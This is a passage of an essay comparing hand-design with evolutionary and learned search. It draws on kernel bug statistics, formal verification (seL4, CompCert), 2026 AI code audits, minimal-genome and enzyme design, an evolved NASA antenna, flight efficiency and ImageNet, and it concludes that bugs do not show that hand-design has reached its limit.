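When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a tag naming the change that introduced it. Qu used these tags to match 125,183 fixes with the changes that introduced the bugs. The oldest bug had lasted 20.7 years, and 13.5 per cent had lasted more than five years. Race conditions lasted 5.1 years on average. These figures exclude undiscovered bugs, and only about 28 per cent of the changes that mention a fix carry the tag.

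Qu also reports that developers are finding bugs faster, since within a year they found none of the bugs introduced in 2010 but 69 per cent of those introduced in 2022. The 2010 figure is hard to believe because kernel developers did not widely use the tag until about 2013, so a bug introduced in 2010 and fixed a few months later would usually be missing from the data. Better testing tools have probably helped, but this comparison exaggerates how much.

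Comparing the last two rows of the table shows that a bug that is hard to find can be quick to fix, and vice versa. Bai and colleagues found that data races, a common type of race condition, took a median of only 15 days to fix once syzbot had caught them, so most of the years in Qu's figure are spent finding them. Bugs in BPF, a facility for running small user-written programs inside the kernel, had the shortest average life of the ten areas that Qu lists, 1.1 years. But once syzbot had reported a BPF bug, it took a median of 212 days to fix, longer than in any other major part of the kernel.

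The fixes themselves are usually small. The median one in the syzbot data changed five lines in one file. On average, about half of the time between crash and fix passed before anyone had posted a first attempt, and another third was syzbot's own delay in confirming that the crash had gone. (The study covers only bugs that developers did eventually fix, so the true delays are longer.)

### Which bugs get past the testers

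In *What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?*, Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) compared 7,128 bugs that reached users with 7,128 that developers caught before release in the same open-source C, C++ and Java projects. When one escaped bug and one caught bug are picked at random, the escaped bug is in the older function about 81 per cent of the time in C and C++, and 69 per cent in Java. In C and C++, programmers had also changed the code around escaped bugs more often. The length of the function made almost no difference.

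Cotroneo and colleagues suggest that old code accumulates unstated assumptions, which a later change can violate without failing any test. The kernel's unwritten rules fit this explanation, but part of the age difference follows from the definitions, because code written since the last release has not reached users and its bugs can't have escaped yet.

The labels are also uncertain. A program sorted the bugs by the wording of the reports. For instance, it treated "steps to reproduce" as a sign that the report came from a user. Reviewers who checked 400 of its decisions disagreed with 12, which is a tolerable error rate.

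Reports of escaped bugs took longer to close than reports of other bugs, with a median of 25 days versus 14 in C and C++, and 28 versus 14 in Java.

### Bugs per line

If every pair of functions were equally likely to clash, a program with twice as many functions would have about four times as many bugs, and about twice as many per line. Bugs per line would keep rising as programs grew, which would strongly support premise 2.

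The Linux kernel more than doubled in size during the period that Palix and colleagues studied, while the number of faults per line fell. Dividing a program into modules ought to have this effect, since it prevents most of the possible clashes between its parts. But developers also gained better tools over those years, and the study covers only a dozen kinds of fault, so it doesn't isolate the effect of size.

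In the NAG library, longer routines had more known defects, as one would expect if each line had the same chance of containing a mistake. Routines with no known defect averaged 69 executable lines, those with one averaged 97 and those with two averaged 124, calculated from Hopkins and Hatton's counts for 2,181 routines. But length accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in the number of defects, and none of the 16 other properties they measured accounted for much more.

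The defects were also clustered. About 80 per cent of the routines had none, while five had nine or ten each. Those five averaged 374 lines, and at the library's usual defect rate each would have had one or two. Once people had found three defects in a routine, there was a 47 per cent chance of finding a fourth, compared with a 20 per cent chance of finding any in a routine picked at random. Hopkins and Hatton suspect that this clustering is mostly random. However, they had no record of how often people used each routine, and some of the routines that seemed free of defects may have had few users.

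On this evidence, larger programs have more bugs in total but not necessarily more per line. A program ten times as long, written to the same standard, will probably contain about ten times as many bugs, though someone who uses only a tenth of it may not notice the difference.

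## Whether bugs show a limit to design

Even if programs have no more bugs per line as they grow, bugs could still limit design. This would happen if nobody could lower the rate and a large enough program with that many bugs per line were useless. A few teams have tried hard to lower the rate and succeeded, but hardly anyone else has been willing to do what that required.

### The Space Shuttle's software

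The program that controlled NASA's Space Shuttle had about 420,000 lines of code. In 1996 the journalist Charles Fishman reported in the magazine *Fast Company* that its last three versions had one error each, and that its last 11 had 17 in total. He wrote that a commercial program of similar complexity would have 5,000.

The 260 people responsible for the program used ordinary methods. They wrote down in great detail what the software should do before anyone changed a line. One change, which let the Shuttle navigate by satellite, affected 6,366 lines and had a specification of 2,500 pages. One group wrote the code and another looked for faults in it. When they found a fault, they fixed it and changed the step in their procedure that had let it through.

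This cost $35 million a year, or about $83 per line. Treating the 32.4 million lines of code in Linux the same way would cost

32.4 million × $83 ≈ $2.7 billion a year

in the dollars of the 1990s, and more than $5 billion today. That is probably too low, because Linux changes faster and has to run on far more kinds of hardware. A few large companies could still afford it if they wanted such a kernel badly enough.

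Fishman could count only the errors that someone had found. All 135 Shuttle missions lasted about three and a half years in total, so a bug that appears once in 5,000 years, like a third of those in IBM's records, would almost certainly not have appeared in flight. Ground testing also missed a timing bug that delayed the first launch by two days in 1981. The bug had a one-in-67 chance of appearing each time the computers started up.

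NASA planned for such mistakes. Four computers ran the same program and could outvote one that broke down, but a bug in the program would affect all four. A fifth computer therefore ran a program that a different company had written. (This helps less than one might hope. In the 1980s John Knight and Nancy Leveson asked students to write 27 independent versions of one program, and found that different versions failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.)

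### What a proof costs

Formal verification is a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets its written specification. The proof covers every possible input, including the 2^64 pairs that are too many to test. The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel kept small by leaving file systems, drivers and most other services to programs outside it.

Trustworthy Systems, the Australian research group behind seL4, says seL4 has 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof covers 7,500 of the C lines and is 200,000 lines long, or 27 for each line it covers. People wrote it by hand, and a program called Isabelle checked it. This work exposed 160 bugs in the C code, only 16 of which had turned up in testing, early use or automatic scans.

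The project took about 25 person-years, including a lot of new research. At that rate (300 verified lines per person-year), Linux would need 108,000 person-years. The team estimated that a second such kernel would take eight person-years, now that the tools exist. At that rate, Linux would need about 35,000.

Both figures hold only if the work grows in proportion to the code. But in 2015, Daniel Matichuk and colleagues measured proofs from seL4 and other projects and found that a proof's length grew roughly with the square of the length of the statement it proved. If so, doubling the length of a statement quadruples the work, and splitting a statement into two independent halves halves the work. Verification therefore depends on good module boundaries, as ordinary programming does.

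*seL4*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, boot code (which starts the machine) and hardware are all correct. Their later paper, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, proves that the machine code does what the C code specifies, so the compiler no longer has to be trusted, though the hardware still does. In 2018 researchers announced Meltdown and Spectre, flaws in most common processors that could leak data between programs even if the software was correct.

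The seL4 white paper describes the kernel as "bug free" with respect to its specification. If that document specifies the wrong behavior, a kernel verified against it will always behave that way.

Verification also answers part of Bach's Complexity Barrier, with its endless chain of ever more masterful debuggers. Finding the seL4 proof took years of skilled work, but checking it is routine because a small core of Isabelle compares each step with a fixed set of logical rules. This check requires no understanding of kernels, so the chain of debuggers can end with the proof checker.

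### A compiler under random testing

A faulty compiler can turn a correct program into an incorrect one. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* describes Csmith, a tool that Regehr and his colleagues built to look for such faults. Csmith generates random but valid C programs. A tester compiles each program with several compilers, runs the compiled versions and compares their outputs. If two outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

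One of them was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its central stages preserve a program's meaning. Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert too, but in parts the proof did not cover. By early 2011, Regehr's group could find no more in CompCert's development version after the equivalent of about six years of testing on one processor, according to a passage quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019). No other compiler they tested did as well.

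Later versions of CompCert failed in a milder way. According to a comment under Regehr's *Trust, But Verify*, after the developers added a larger integer type, Csmith found unhandled cases that made the compiler stop with an internal error. This did not contradict the proof, which guarantees that any code CompCert produces is correct, but not that it will always produce code.

People can safely leave writing proofs to an unreliable author, because a machine rejects every invalid proof. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text and code, are getting good at writing them. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues (2025) gave off-the-shelf models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the problems in Dafny, a language designed for this purpose, and on 27 per cent of those in Lean, a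 more general proof language. On an older set of Dafny problems, the best score had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

Most of these programs were small and came with a specification, so nobody can use the percentages to estimate how much work it would take to verify a kernel. If proofs do become easy to produce, most of the work will be writing specifications. As we saw, Linux's developers have not written down many of its rules.

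### The code audits of 2026

Reading code closely for mistakes requires no formal specification. In 2026, language models began doing this on a very large scale. They mostly looked for vulnerabilities, which are bugs that an attacker could exploit.

The AI company Anthropic announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found a 27-year-old vulnerability in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, a library for handling video. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching the mistake. Developers have since fixed both vulnerabilities.

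*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the FFmpeg mistake to 2003. It became a vulnerability only in 2010, when someone reorganised the code, which fits Cotroneo and colleagues' suggestion that old code accumulates assumptions that later changes violate. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings, which is a few hundred dollars per finding. The run that found the 27-year-old bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it.

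Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its models' findings in open-source software. On 2 November they were:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94 per cent of the candidates they reviewed, but we can't assume the same rate for the other 31,590, because Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones for review. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) adds that the confirmed findings include duplicates and bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix. More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check.

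A smaller Microsoft search of Linux produced 59 bug reports and 38 merged fixes (Zhang, 2026, *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*). One researcher and one intern did the work in three months and covered only part of the kernel, according to ITPro's *AI discovers another decade-old security flaw*. The bugs were over eight years old on average, and three were over 20.

Eight years seems to conflict with the average lifetime of about two years that Qu measured, but the two figures describe different groups of bugs. Suppose programmers add bugs at a steady rate, and nine in ten last one year while the tenth lasts 11. The average lifetime is two years. At any given moment, though, 55 per cent of the bugs in the program are of the long-lived kind, and the average age of all of them is

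0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 5.5 ≈ 3.25 years

A scan finds bugs present at one moment, so it finds many old ones even if most bugs are removed soon after they are introduced.

The flood of reports shows up in Linux's own records of CVEs, which are entries in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) puts the number of CVEs fixed per release at roughly 500 for much of the version 6 series, over 1,000 for version 7.0 and over 1,500 for 7.2. Linux Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release* points out that people are finding more vulnerabilities, which doesn't mean that the kernel contains more.

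The number exaggerates the danger. In 2024 the kernel's developers gained the power to issue CVEs themselves, and TuxCare's *3 Months of Kernel CVEs* (2024) found that they mostly issued them for trivial bug fixes. But that change came too early to explain the recent jump, since TechSpot (2026) gives a steady average of about 500 from version 6.9, released after the change, to version 6.19.

### Repair lags behind discovery

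In June the Atlantic Council, a think tank, counted 97 patches for the 1,596 vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported by then, or one for every 16.5 reports. By November there was one patch for every eight reports. Both ratios may make repair look slower than it is, because some maintainers publish fixes without announcing them. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 vulnerabilities that developers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

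The repairs are often small, as they were in the syzbot data. Anthropic blames the delay on the limited number of people who can check reports, write fixes and distribute them. Users then have to test the new version, since a stricter check may reject inputs that used to work. Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* says this commonly takes two to six weeks for ordinary packages.

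Jakub Kicinski, who maintains Linux's networking code, said his team was "completely overwhelmed". He estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches it handled in one cycle were low-priority fixes, clean-ups or clarifications that AI had prompted. The developers have responded partly by deleting code. One of them proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of networking drivers for old hardware, because somebody had to investigate every bug reported in them, even if nobody still used the devices.

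Fixes may be catching up with bug reports. By November, there were more AI-written fixes than bug reports for BPF, a part of the Linux kernel, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

### Two readings of the audits

A defender of premise 2 can point out that there were more latent bugs than most people had thought. Skilled reviewers had overlooked some of them for decades, even in OpenBSD. This is good evidence that people do not fully understand the large programs they write.

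However, the price of finding a bug has fallen sharply, so many of these bugs probably survived because looking for them was expensive. The testing bound applies to programmers who wait for a program to fail, but someone who reads the code can notice a mistake that would cause a failure only once in 5,000 years. The slow improvement in Adams's records therefore reflects a limit on debugging by waiting for failures, which is no longer the only method engineers have.

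The defender might reply that the models reading the code are products of search, so hand-design needed outside help. I think it did need help finding the bugs. But the corrected kernel is still hand-designed, since people chose its parts and can say what each is for. The auditors also did not find that programmers had to abandon its design and start again.

OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux also worked throughout the years when nobody knew about these bugs. So we can't judge from the number of bugs alone whether a design method, or natural selection, has reached its limit.

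### Defects in organisms

The half-dozen or so new mutations in a child's functional DNA add to many inherited ones. Daniel MacArthur and colleagues estimated in 2012 that a typical healthy person carries about 100 variants that stop a gene from working, and has about 20 genes with no working copy.

People can be healthy despite this because many genes matter only in some circumstances, and because people have two copies of most genes, so a working copy can hide a serious fault in the other. A study of the Hutterites, a religious community with detailed family records, suggested that the average person carries about 0.6 mutations that would cause sterility or death before adulthood in someone who inherited the same one from both parents. Doctors know of several thousand diseases that a fault in a single gene can cause.

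Cells also make errors copying their DNA as the body grows and renews itself. If a mutation makes a cell divide faster, that cell leaves more descendants, so selection inside the body can favour cells that form a deadly cancer. About one person in five develops cancer.

Broken genes and cancer are more like corrupted files than bugs, because something has damaged a working original. Computers copy files almost perfectly, so software has very few such defects. It is fairer to compare bugs with flaws that every member of a species shares, such as the giraffe's detouring nerve. In the human eye, the nerve fibres lie in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap in that layer, which causes a blind spot. Octopuses have similar eyes but no blind spot, because their fibres lie behind the cells. Food and air also cross paths in the human throat, so people can choke.

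The closest biological counterpart to a latent bug is probably the human need for vitamin C. Most mammals make their own, but a gene required for this stopped working in an ancestor of monkeys and apes tens of millions of years ago. The loss did little harm to animals that ate fruit, but it caused scurvy in sailors who went months without vitamin C.

### Correct systems and workable ones

A system is correct if it meets its specification in every case, and workable if it fails rarely or mildly enough to be worth having. seL4 is correct, given its assumptions, and Linux is workable. An organism can only be workable, because nobody wrote a specification for it.

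Natural selection keeps organisms workable partly by discarding failed copies. Perhaps half of human embryos die before birth, many before anyone knows about the pregnancy, and an abnormal number of chromosomes accounts for about half of early miscarriages. Engineers usually can't rely on this. Every copy of a program has the same bugs, so discarding the bad copies would mean discarding all of them. Chip makers test their chips and discard those with manufacturing defects, but any mistakes in the design remain in the chips they keep.

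Even after all this discarding, organisms are not obviously more reliable than machines. In rich countries people are least likely to die at around the age of ten, when the risk is about one in 10,000 a year. That is one death in

10,000 × 8,766 hours ≈ 88 million hours

The target for each of an airliner's most critical functions is one failure in a billion hours, which is about 11 times stricter than children's hourly death rate. The comparison is rough because the airliner figure is a target for a single function rather than a measured rate, and because many children's deaths come from accidents. Airliners also depend on maintenance crews, unlike children.

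### Sudden failures

A better defence of premise 2 is that software fails more abruptly. One wrong character can stop a whole program, while most changes to one base of DNA have no noticeable effect. In 2006 a Japanese team tried to delete 4,288 genes from *E. coli*, one at a time, and got living bacteria in 3,985 cases. Few programs would survive the loss of any one of 93 per cent of their functions. (The bacteria had rich food and no competitors, so many of the missing genes would have mattered elsewhere.)

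Software is less brittle than its reputation suggests, though. In *Software Mutational Robustness* (2014), Eric Schulte and colleagues made random changes to the code of 22 programs. After more than 30 per cent of the changes, the program still passed all its tests. The tests must have missed some damage, but even a much lower figure would be surprising if every line were critical.

Organisms can fail suddenly too. A person whose heart stops for ten minutes usually dies, whereas people routinely restart crashed computers and restore their files from a backup.

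The largest sudden failures come from identical copies. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Evolved organisms are vulnerable in the same way when they lack variety. In the 1840s a single disease ruined much of Ireland's potato crop, most of which was one variety that farmers grew from pieces of the previous year's potatoes. Engineers can get some protection from spare parts and independently written programs, as NASA did, but most software companies decide it isn't worth the money.

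So premise 2 is wrong as it stands. Bugs show that people can't yet make software as large as Linux correct at a price its users would pay, but that doesn't mean people are close to the largest system they can make workable.

The narrower claim still matters where a single failure would be a disaster, or where someone is trying to cause a failure. A bug that would appear by accident once in 5,000 years can appear tomorrow if an attacker looks for it. But premise 2 supports the argument about general intelligence only if a designed mind must be correct to work at all. Human minds are the standard example of general intelligence, even though they forget names, see optical illusions and make mistakes in arithmetic.

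## Problems on which both hand-design and search have been tried

Tasks that people have attempted by both hand-design and search allow a more direct comparison of the two than counting bugs does. The best-documented examples include designing a single molecule, a working cell, an antenna and an image-recognition system.

### An enzyme for a reaction nature ignored

In the Kemp elimination, a base (a chemical group that attracts protons) pulls a proton off a carbon atom and a ring in the molecule opens. No known natural enzyme evolved to speed up this reaction, so designers have no natural example to copy. They have long used the reaction to test their methods.

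Chemists rate an enzyme by its catalytic efficiency, k_cat/K_M. Here k_cat is the largest number of molecules that one enzyme can convert per second, and K_M is the concentration at which it works at half that speed. When the starting molecule is scarce, at a concentration [S], each enzyme converts about

(k_cat/K_M) × [S] molecules per second

The median natural enzyme has an efficiency of about 100,000 M⁻¹s⁻¹, where M stands for moles per litre. At a substrate concentration of a millionth of a mole per litre, each enzyme molecule converts about one substrate molecule every ten seconds.

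In 2008 Daniela Röthlisberger and colleagues used quantum mechanics to calculate which chemical groups would help the reaction most and where they should sit. They then used a program to search for known proteins that could hold the groups in those positions and to redesign the protein around them. They made 59 of the designs, and eight worked, according to *Recent advances in rational approaches for enzyme engineering* (2012). All eight were slow. One, KE07, would have taken about 23 hours per molecule under the conditions above.

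The researchers then used directed evolution, in which they mutated the gene for the enzyme, made the variants, kept the fastest and repeated. Another design, KE59, became several thousand times more efficient after they stabilised it and put it through 16 rounds.

Afterwards the researchers could explain part of the improvement. The evolved enzymes were more stable and held the target molecule more tightly. According to the Baker Lab, the University of Washington group that led the work, crystal structures showed that the original designs had been correct almost to the atom. That isn't accurate enough, because a shift of a few tenths of an angstrom (an angstrom is a ten-billionth of a metre) can make an enzyme lose most of its efficiency.

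Another group's first enzyme design, HG-1, did not catalyze the reaction. According to *Electrostatics as a Guiding Principle in Understanding and Designing Enzymes*, the designers then changed the geometry of the active site (the pocket where the reaction happens) and made the protein less flexible. The new version, HG-3, converted up to 0.68 molecules per second. Directed evolution then raised this rate to about 700 per second.

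In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes*, Listov, Vos and colleagues (2025) reached similar efficiencies without any laboratory evolution, after years in which search had looked clearly better. On a computer, they recombined fragments of natural proteins from one family into thousands of new backbones, stabilised these, and fitted the catalytic groups into them. They made 73 of the millions of resulting candidates, and three worked, about as well as the 2008 designs. They then used software to redesign the active sites of the best two, and made 18 of the new versions.

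| Enzyme | How people made it | Efficiency (M⁻¹s⁻¹) | Time per molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| KE07 | Computational design, 2008 | 12 | 23 hours |
| KE07 | Directed evolution of that design | 2,600 | 6 minutes |
| KE59 | Computational design, 2008 | 163 | 1.7 hours |
| KE59 | Directed evolution of that design | up to 600,000 | 1.7 seconds |
| Des27 | Computational design, 2025 | 130 | 2 hours |
| Des27.7 | Redesign of the active site | 12,700 | 79 seconds |
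| Des27.7, one part replaced | One more designed change | 123,000 | 8 seconds |

For two decades, designers had wrongly assumed that the active site needed an amino acid with a flat ring to grip the target molecule, and Listov and colleagues had built this rule into every step. When they tried leucine, which has no ring, they got the enzyme in the last row, which was ten times as efficient.

The designers could also explain the purpose of most of their changes. The protein was inactive without the designed active site, and leaving out only the stabilising changes reduced its efficiency from 12,700 to 2,900.

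How much of this is hand-design? A program that generates millions of variants and keeps the ones with the best scores is doing search. People chose the chemical mechanism and wrote the scoring rules from physics, and the backbones came from natural selection. What changed between 2008 and 2025 was largely where the search took place. The computer model had become accurate enough to replace most of the trials in the laboratory. (*Emergence of specific binding and catalysis from a designed generalist binding protein* (2025) shows that people can do without the evolved backbone too, since it starts from a protein that people had designed from scratch, but it still relies on directed evolution to improve the result.)

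Search still leads in some areas. *Protein engineering* (2026), a review, concludes that even the improved designs generally fall short of natural enzymes and of enzymes produced by extensive directed evolution. When Listov and colleagues claim to match natural enzymes, they mean the median one. Their best enzyme converts 30 molecules per second, which is three times the natural median but far below the 700 of the evolved HG-3. Removing one proton is also a much simpler task than what many natural enzymes do.

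Researchers have also used design methods in directed evolution. Patsch and colleagues (2024), in *Enriching productive mutational paths accelerates enzyme evolution*, removed destabilizing mutations before building their variants and needed only five rounds of evolution. Their enzyme is about as active as the evolved HG-3 but differs from it in 29 places, so the problem has more than one good solution.

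### A bacterium with as few genes as possible

Researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute wanted a cell simple enough that they could find out what every gene in it does. They started with a synthetic copy of the genome of *Mycoplasma mycoides*, which has 901 genes, and tried to remove every gene that the bacterium doesn't need in a rich broth.

In *Design and synthesis of a minimal bacterial genome*, Hutchison, Chuang and colleagues (2016) report that they based their first design on the published literature and some early experiments on which genes the cell could lose. To find faults more easily, they divided the design into eight segments and tested each one in a cell that kept the other seven-eighths of the original genome. Only one segment produced living cells, and those grew poorly.

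The researchers then collected better data using transposons, pieces of DNA that insert themselves at random and break whatever gene they land in. They pooled about 80,000 colonies and checked which genes contained insertions, once at the start and again after more than 40 generations. They found 240 genes that cells needed to survive and 432 that seemed dispensable. To their surprise, cells could survive without one of the other 229 genes but grew more slowly, so the rest of the population outgrew them. The first design had relied only on early samples and had deleted many genes of this kind.

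In the second design, each of the eight segments worked when tested separately, but a genome made from all eight did not. Bacteria often have two genes for the same essential job. A cell can lose either of them but not both, and an experiment that breaks one gene at a time will therefore class both as dispensable. Among 432 apparently dispensable genes there are

432 × 431 ÷ 2 = 93,096

possible pairs. The researchers did not test them all. They mixed old and new segments until some combinations lived, looked for genes that had become essential in those cells, and drew up a list of 26 that might need to go back.

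Natural selection corrected some of the design errors. Cells with one of the redesigned segments grew very slowly for six days, and then patches of faster-growing cells appeared. The researchers sequenced these and found mutations that had switched an essential gene back on. The designers had accidentally deleted the DNA that controlled it.

The fourth design produced JCVI-syn3.0, which has 473 genes and doubles every three hours. *Mycoplasma genitalium*, which has the smallest known genome of any natural bacterium that can grow by itself, has 525 genes and doubles every 16 hours. This doesn't quite show that the designers outdid natural selection, since *M. genitalium* has to survive in a human body and syn3.0 lives in a flask. The designers also started from an evolved genome and wrote hardly any of the genes themselves. Their editing was poor at first. The first design deleted 111 of the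 genes that are in syn3.0 and kept 100 others that the cell turned out not to need.

The new cells also grew into long filaments and odd bubbles. Breuer, Earnest, Merryman and colleagues (2019) report in *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* that a different version of one segment restored a consistent shape. In 2023, Roy Moger-Reischer and colleagues reported that the deletions had reduced the fitness of a minimal cell of this family by more than half, but that it regained the lost fitness after 2,000 generations of laboratory evolution.

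In a more successful experiment, the designers rearranged an eighth of the original genome to group genes with related functions. The cells grew about as fast as before. At least some of the disorder in a genome is therefore unnecessary, and people can remove it without knowing what all the genes do.

Hutchison and colleagues could not give a specific function for 149 of syn3.0's 473 genes. For 84 of these, they could name a general type of protein, such as a transporter, without knowing what it transported. They could not identify even a general type for the other 65.

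The number slightly overstates how little biologists knew. Danchin (2021) points out in *Three overlooked key functional classes for building up minimal synthetic cells* that different organisms can do the same job with unrelated genes, so a gene with an unfamiliar sequence may still have a familiar function. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) approached the problem as an engineer might, asking which jobs a cell must do and then looking for genes that could do them.

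Ten years after the minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0 was built, the functions of many of its genes are still unknown. Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) counted 56 genes that had no informative description even after Danchin and Fang's work. By comparing sequences and predicted protein shapes, they found clues to the functions of 16, leaving 40 unexplained. Nobody has yet confirmed the new predictions by experiment. Several of the 16 proteins resemble toxins or enzymes but lack the chemical groups that would make them work, so it is still unclear why the cell needs them.

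### A tone detector and a space antenna

Thompson evolved a circuit that used 32 logic cells to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. An engineer who may use a clock can easily design a circuit for this task, although Thompson's is often cited as something no engineer could have designed. If the clock ticks a million times per second, one cycle of the lower tone lasts 1,000 ticks and one of the higher tone lasts 100. A simple counter can distinguish these, and it will work on any chip of the same type and at any normal temperature.

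Thompson did not allow the circuit to use a clock. Its logic cells react within nanoseconds, so it had to measure times tens of thousands of times longer than the cells' delays, and engineers have no standard method for doing that with so few cells. Search outperformed hand-design under this restriction, but almost no customer would impose it. Thompson and Paul Layzell later analysed the circuit in detail, but could explain only part of how it keeps time.

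Engineers designed antennas for NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission both by hand and with an evolutionary algorithm. The mission's three small satellites, launched in 2006, needed antennas a few centimetres across that would send and receive at two frequencies and cover a wide range of angles. A contractor hand-designed a standard type of antenna made of four wires wound into a helix. Jason Lohn, Gregory Hornby and colleagues at NASA's Ames Research Center used an evolutionary algorithm that generated random bent-wire shapes, simulated how each would radiate, and bred new designs from the best.

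The evolved antenna looked like a badly mangled paper clip. According to Hornby's team, a pair of the evolved antennas was 93 per cent efficient, compared with 38 per cent for a pair of the hand-designed ones, and took three person-months to develop instead of five. When NASA changed the satellites' orbit, and with it the requirements, the team changed the scoring and evolved a new antenna in about a month, and the evolved antennas flew on the satellites.

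Nobody has a neat explanation for each bend in the wire, but this matters much less than it does for Thompson's circuit. The simulation uses Maxwell's equations, which engineers trust, and the team measured the finished antennas before launch. Anyone can build another antenna from the same drawing and expect it to work.

### Birds and aircraft

For centuries, people tried and failed to copy the way birds fly. Progress came after George Cayley proposed in 1799 to use a fixed wing for lift and a separate mechanism for thrust, whereas a bird's wings provide both.

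In *Comparison of naturally evolved and engineered solutions* (2019), AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, planned to measure how engineers catch up with evolution on problems such as flight. One measure is the mass an aircraft moves multiplied by the distance, per joule of energy. AI Impacts puts the Wright brothers' first aeroplane, the Flyer of 1903, at 0.02 to 0.06 kg·m/J, and their Model B of 1910 at 0.036 to 0.12 kg·m/J, about twice as efficient.

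For a bird, take the bar-tailed godwit that scientists tracked from Alaska to New Zealand in 2007. It flew about 11,700 km without stopping. If it weighed 485 g at the start and burned 230 g of fat, its average mass was 0.37 kg and it used about 9 million joules:

0.37 × 11,700,000 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.48 kg·m/J

A Boeing 747-400 that takes off at 400 tonnes and burns 165 tonnes of fuel over 13,000 km uses about 7.1 trillion joules:

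317,500 × 13,000,000 ÷ 7,100,000,000,000 ≈ 0.58 kg·m/J

Both results are rough, because the bird's weights are estimates and the airliner's fuel use depends on the wind and the load. They are close enough to treat as equal. The Wright Flyer was about ten times worse than the godwit, and designers closed that gap in about a human lifetime.

Which flyer performs best depends on the measure. The godwit flies about 1,300 metres per kilojoule, the Flyer flew 0.08 to 0.17 metres, and the 747 flies less than two millimetres. But the 747 carries hundreds of people and travels about fifteen times as fast as the godwit. The godwit finds its own food and can reproduce.

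Hand-design succeeded at flight, but the Wright brothers didn't work from theory alone. When their gliders produced less lift than they expected from published tables, they built a wind tunnel and tested up to 200 small model wings in it. They had a theory of which measurements mattered, and used trial and error to find the values.

### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. In its yearly contest, programs were trained on 1.2 million examples and then had to sort new pictures into 1,000 categories, including over a hundred breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per picture, and it got the picture wrong if none of them was right.

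Until 2012, the leading programs relied on features that people had designed. One of these, called SIFT, divides a small patch of the picture into a grid of 16 squares and records how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions in each square. The resulting 16 × 8 = 128 numbers change little if the lighting changes or someone tilts the camera. In the last step, even these programs used search, as a learning algorithm worked out which combinations of such numbers went with which label.

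In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered the ImageNet image-recognition contest with a neural network, later known as AlexNet, that learned its features from the pictures. It had eight layers and 60 million parameters, and trained for about a week on two graphics chips. It failed on 15.3 per cent of the pictures, while the best entry with hand-designed features failed on 26.2 per cent, slightly more than the previous year's winner. By 2017 the best networks failed on under 3 per cent, and research on hand-designed features for this task had largely stopped.

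The network's first layer had learned to detect edges at various angles and patches of colour, much like the detectors people had been designing by hand. The designers had been right about the first step of seeing, but nobody knew how to write down the later steps, such as how to tell a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier in any pose and any light.

### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning (training by reward), drew a general conclusion from cases like this in his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". He argued that over 70 years of AI research, the methods that worked best in the end were general ones that could use more computing power, while methods built on researchers' knowledge of a subject did better at first and then stopped improving. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. Cyc, a project that has spent decades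 writing down common sense by hand, may be another.

He explains that the available computing power hardly changes during a project of two or three years, so researchers can improve their program fastest by adding knowledge. But if the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys 2^10, or about 1,000 times, as much after 20 years, and methods that can use the extra power overtake those that can't. Sutton adds that built-in knowledge tends to make a program more complicated, and so less able to use the extra power. The lesson is bitter because researchers had put their own understanding into the methods that lost.

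(Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that scale. By search he means looking ahead through possible moves, as a chess program does. Both count as search in the broad sense.)

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who is not the Brooks of *No Silver Bullet*, replied within days in "A Better Lesson". He argued that people were still using their ingenuity, but to design networks and prepare data instead of designing features, and that they then failed to count it. His main example was convolution, used in AlexNet, in which the network applies the same small detector at every position in the picture.

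AlexNet's first layer shows how much this one idea is worth. It has 96 detectors, each with 363 weights, and applies them at 3,025 positions. With shared detectors, the layer needs

96 × 363 = 34,848 weights

If the layer used a separate set of weights for every position, it would need about 105 million weights, 3,025 times as many, and would have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the picture. People built in the knowledge that an object looks the same wherever it is.

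Sutton had himself mentioned convolution as an example of how little knowledge modern networks need. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google trained a type of network with very little built-in knowledge of pictures. It did worse than comparable networks with convolution when trained on only ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures, but as well or better after training on 300 million.

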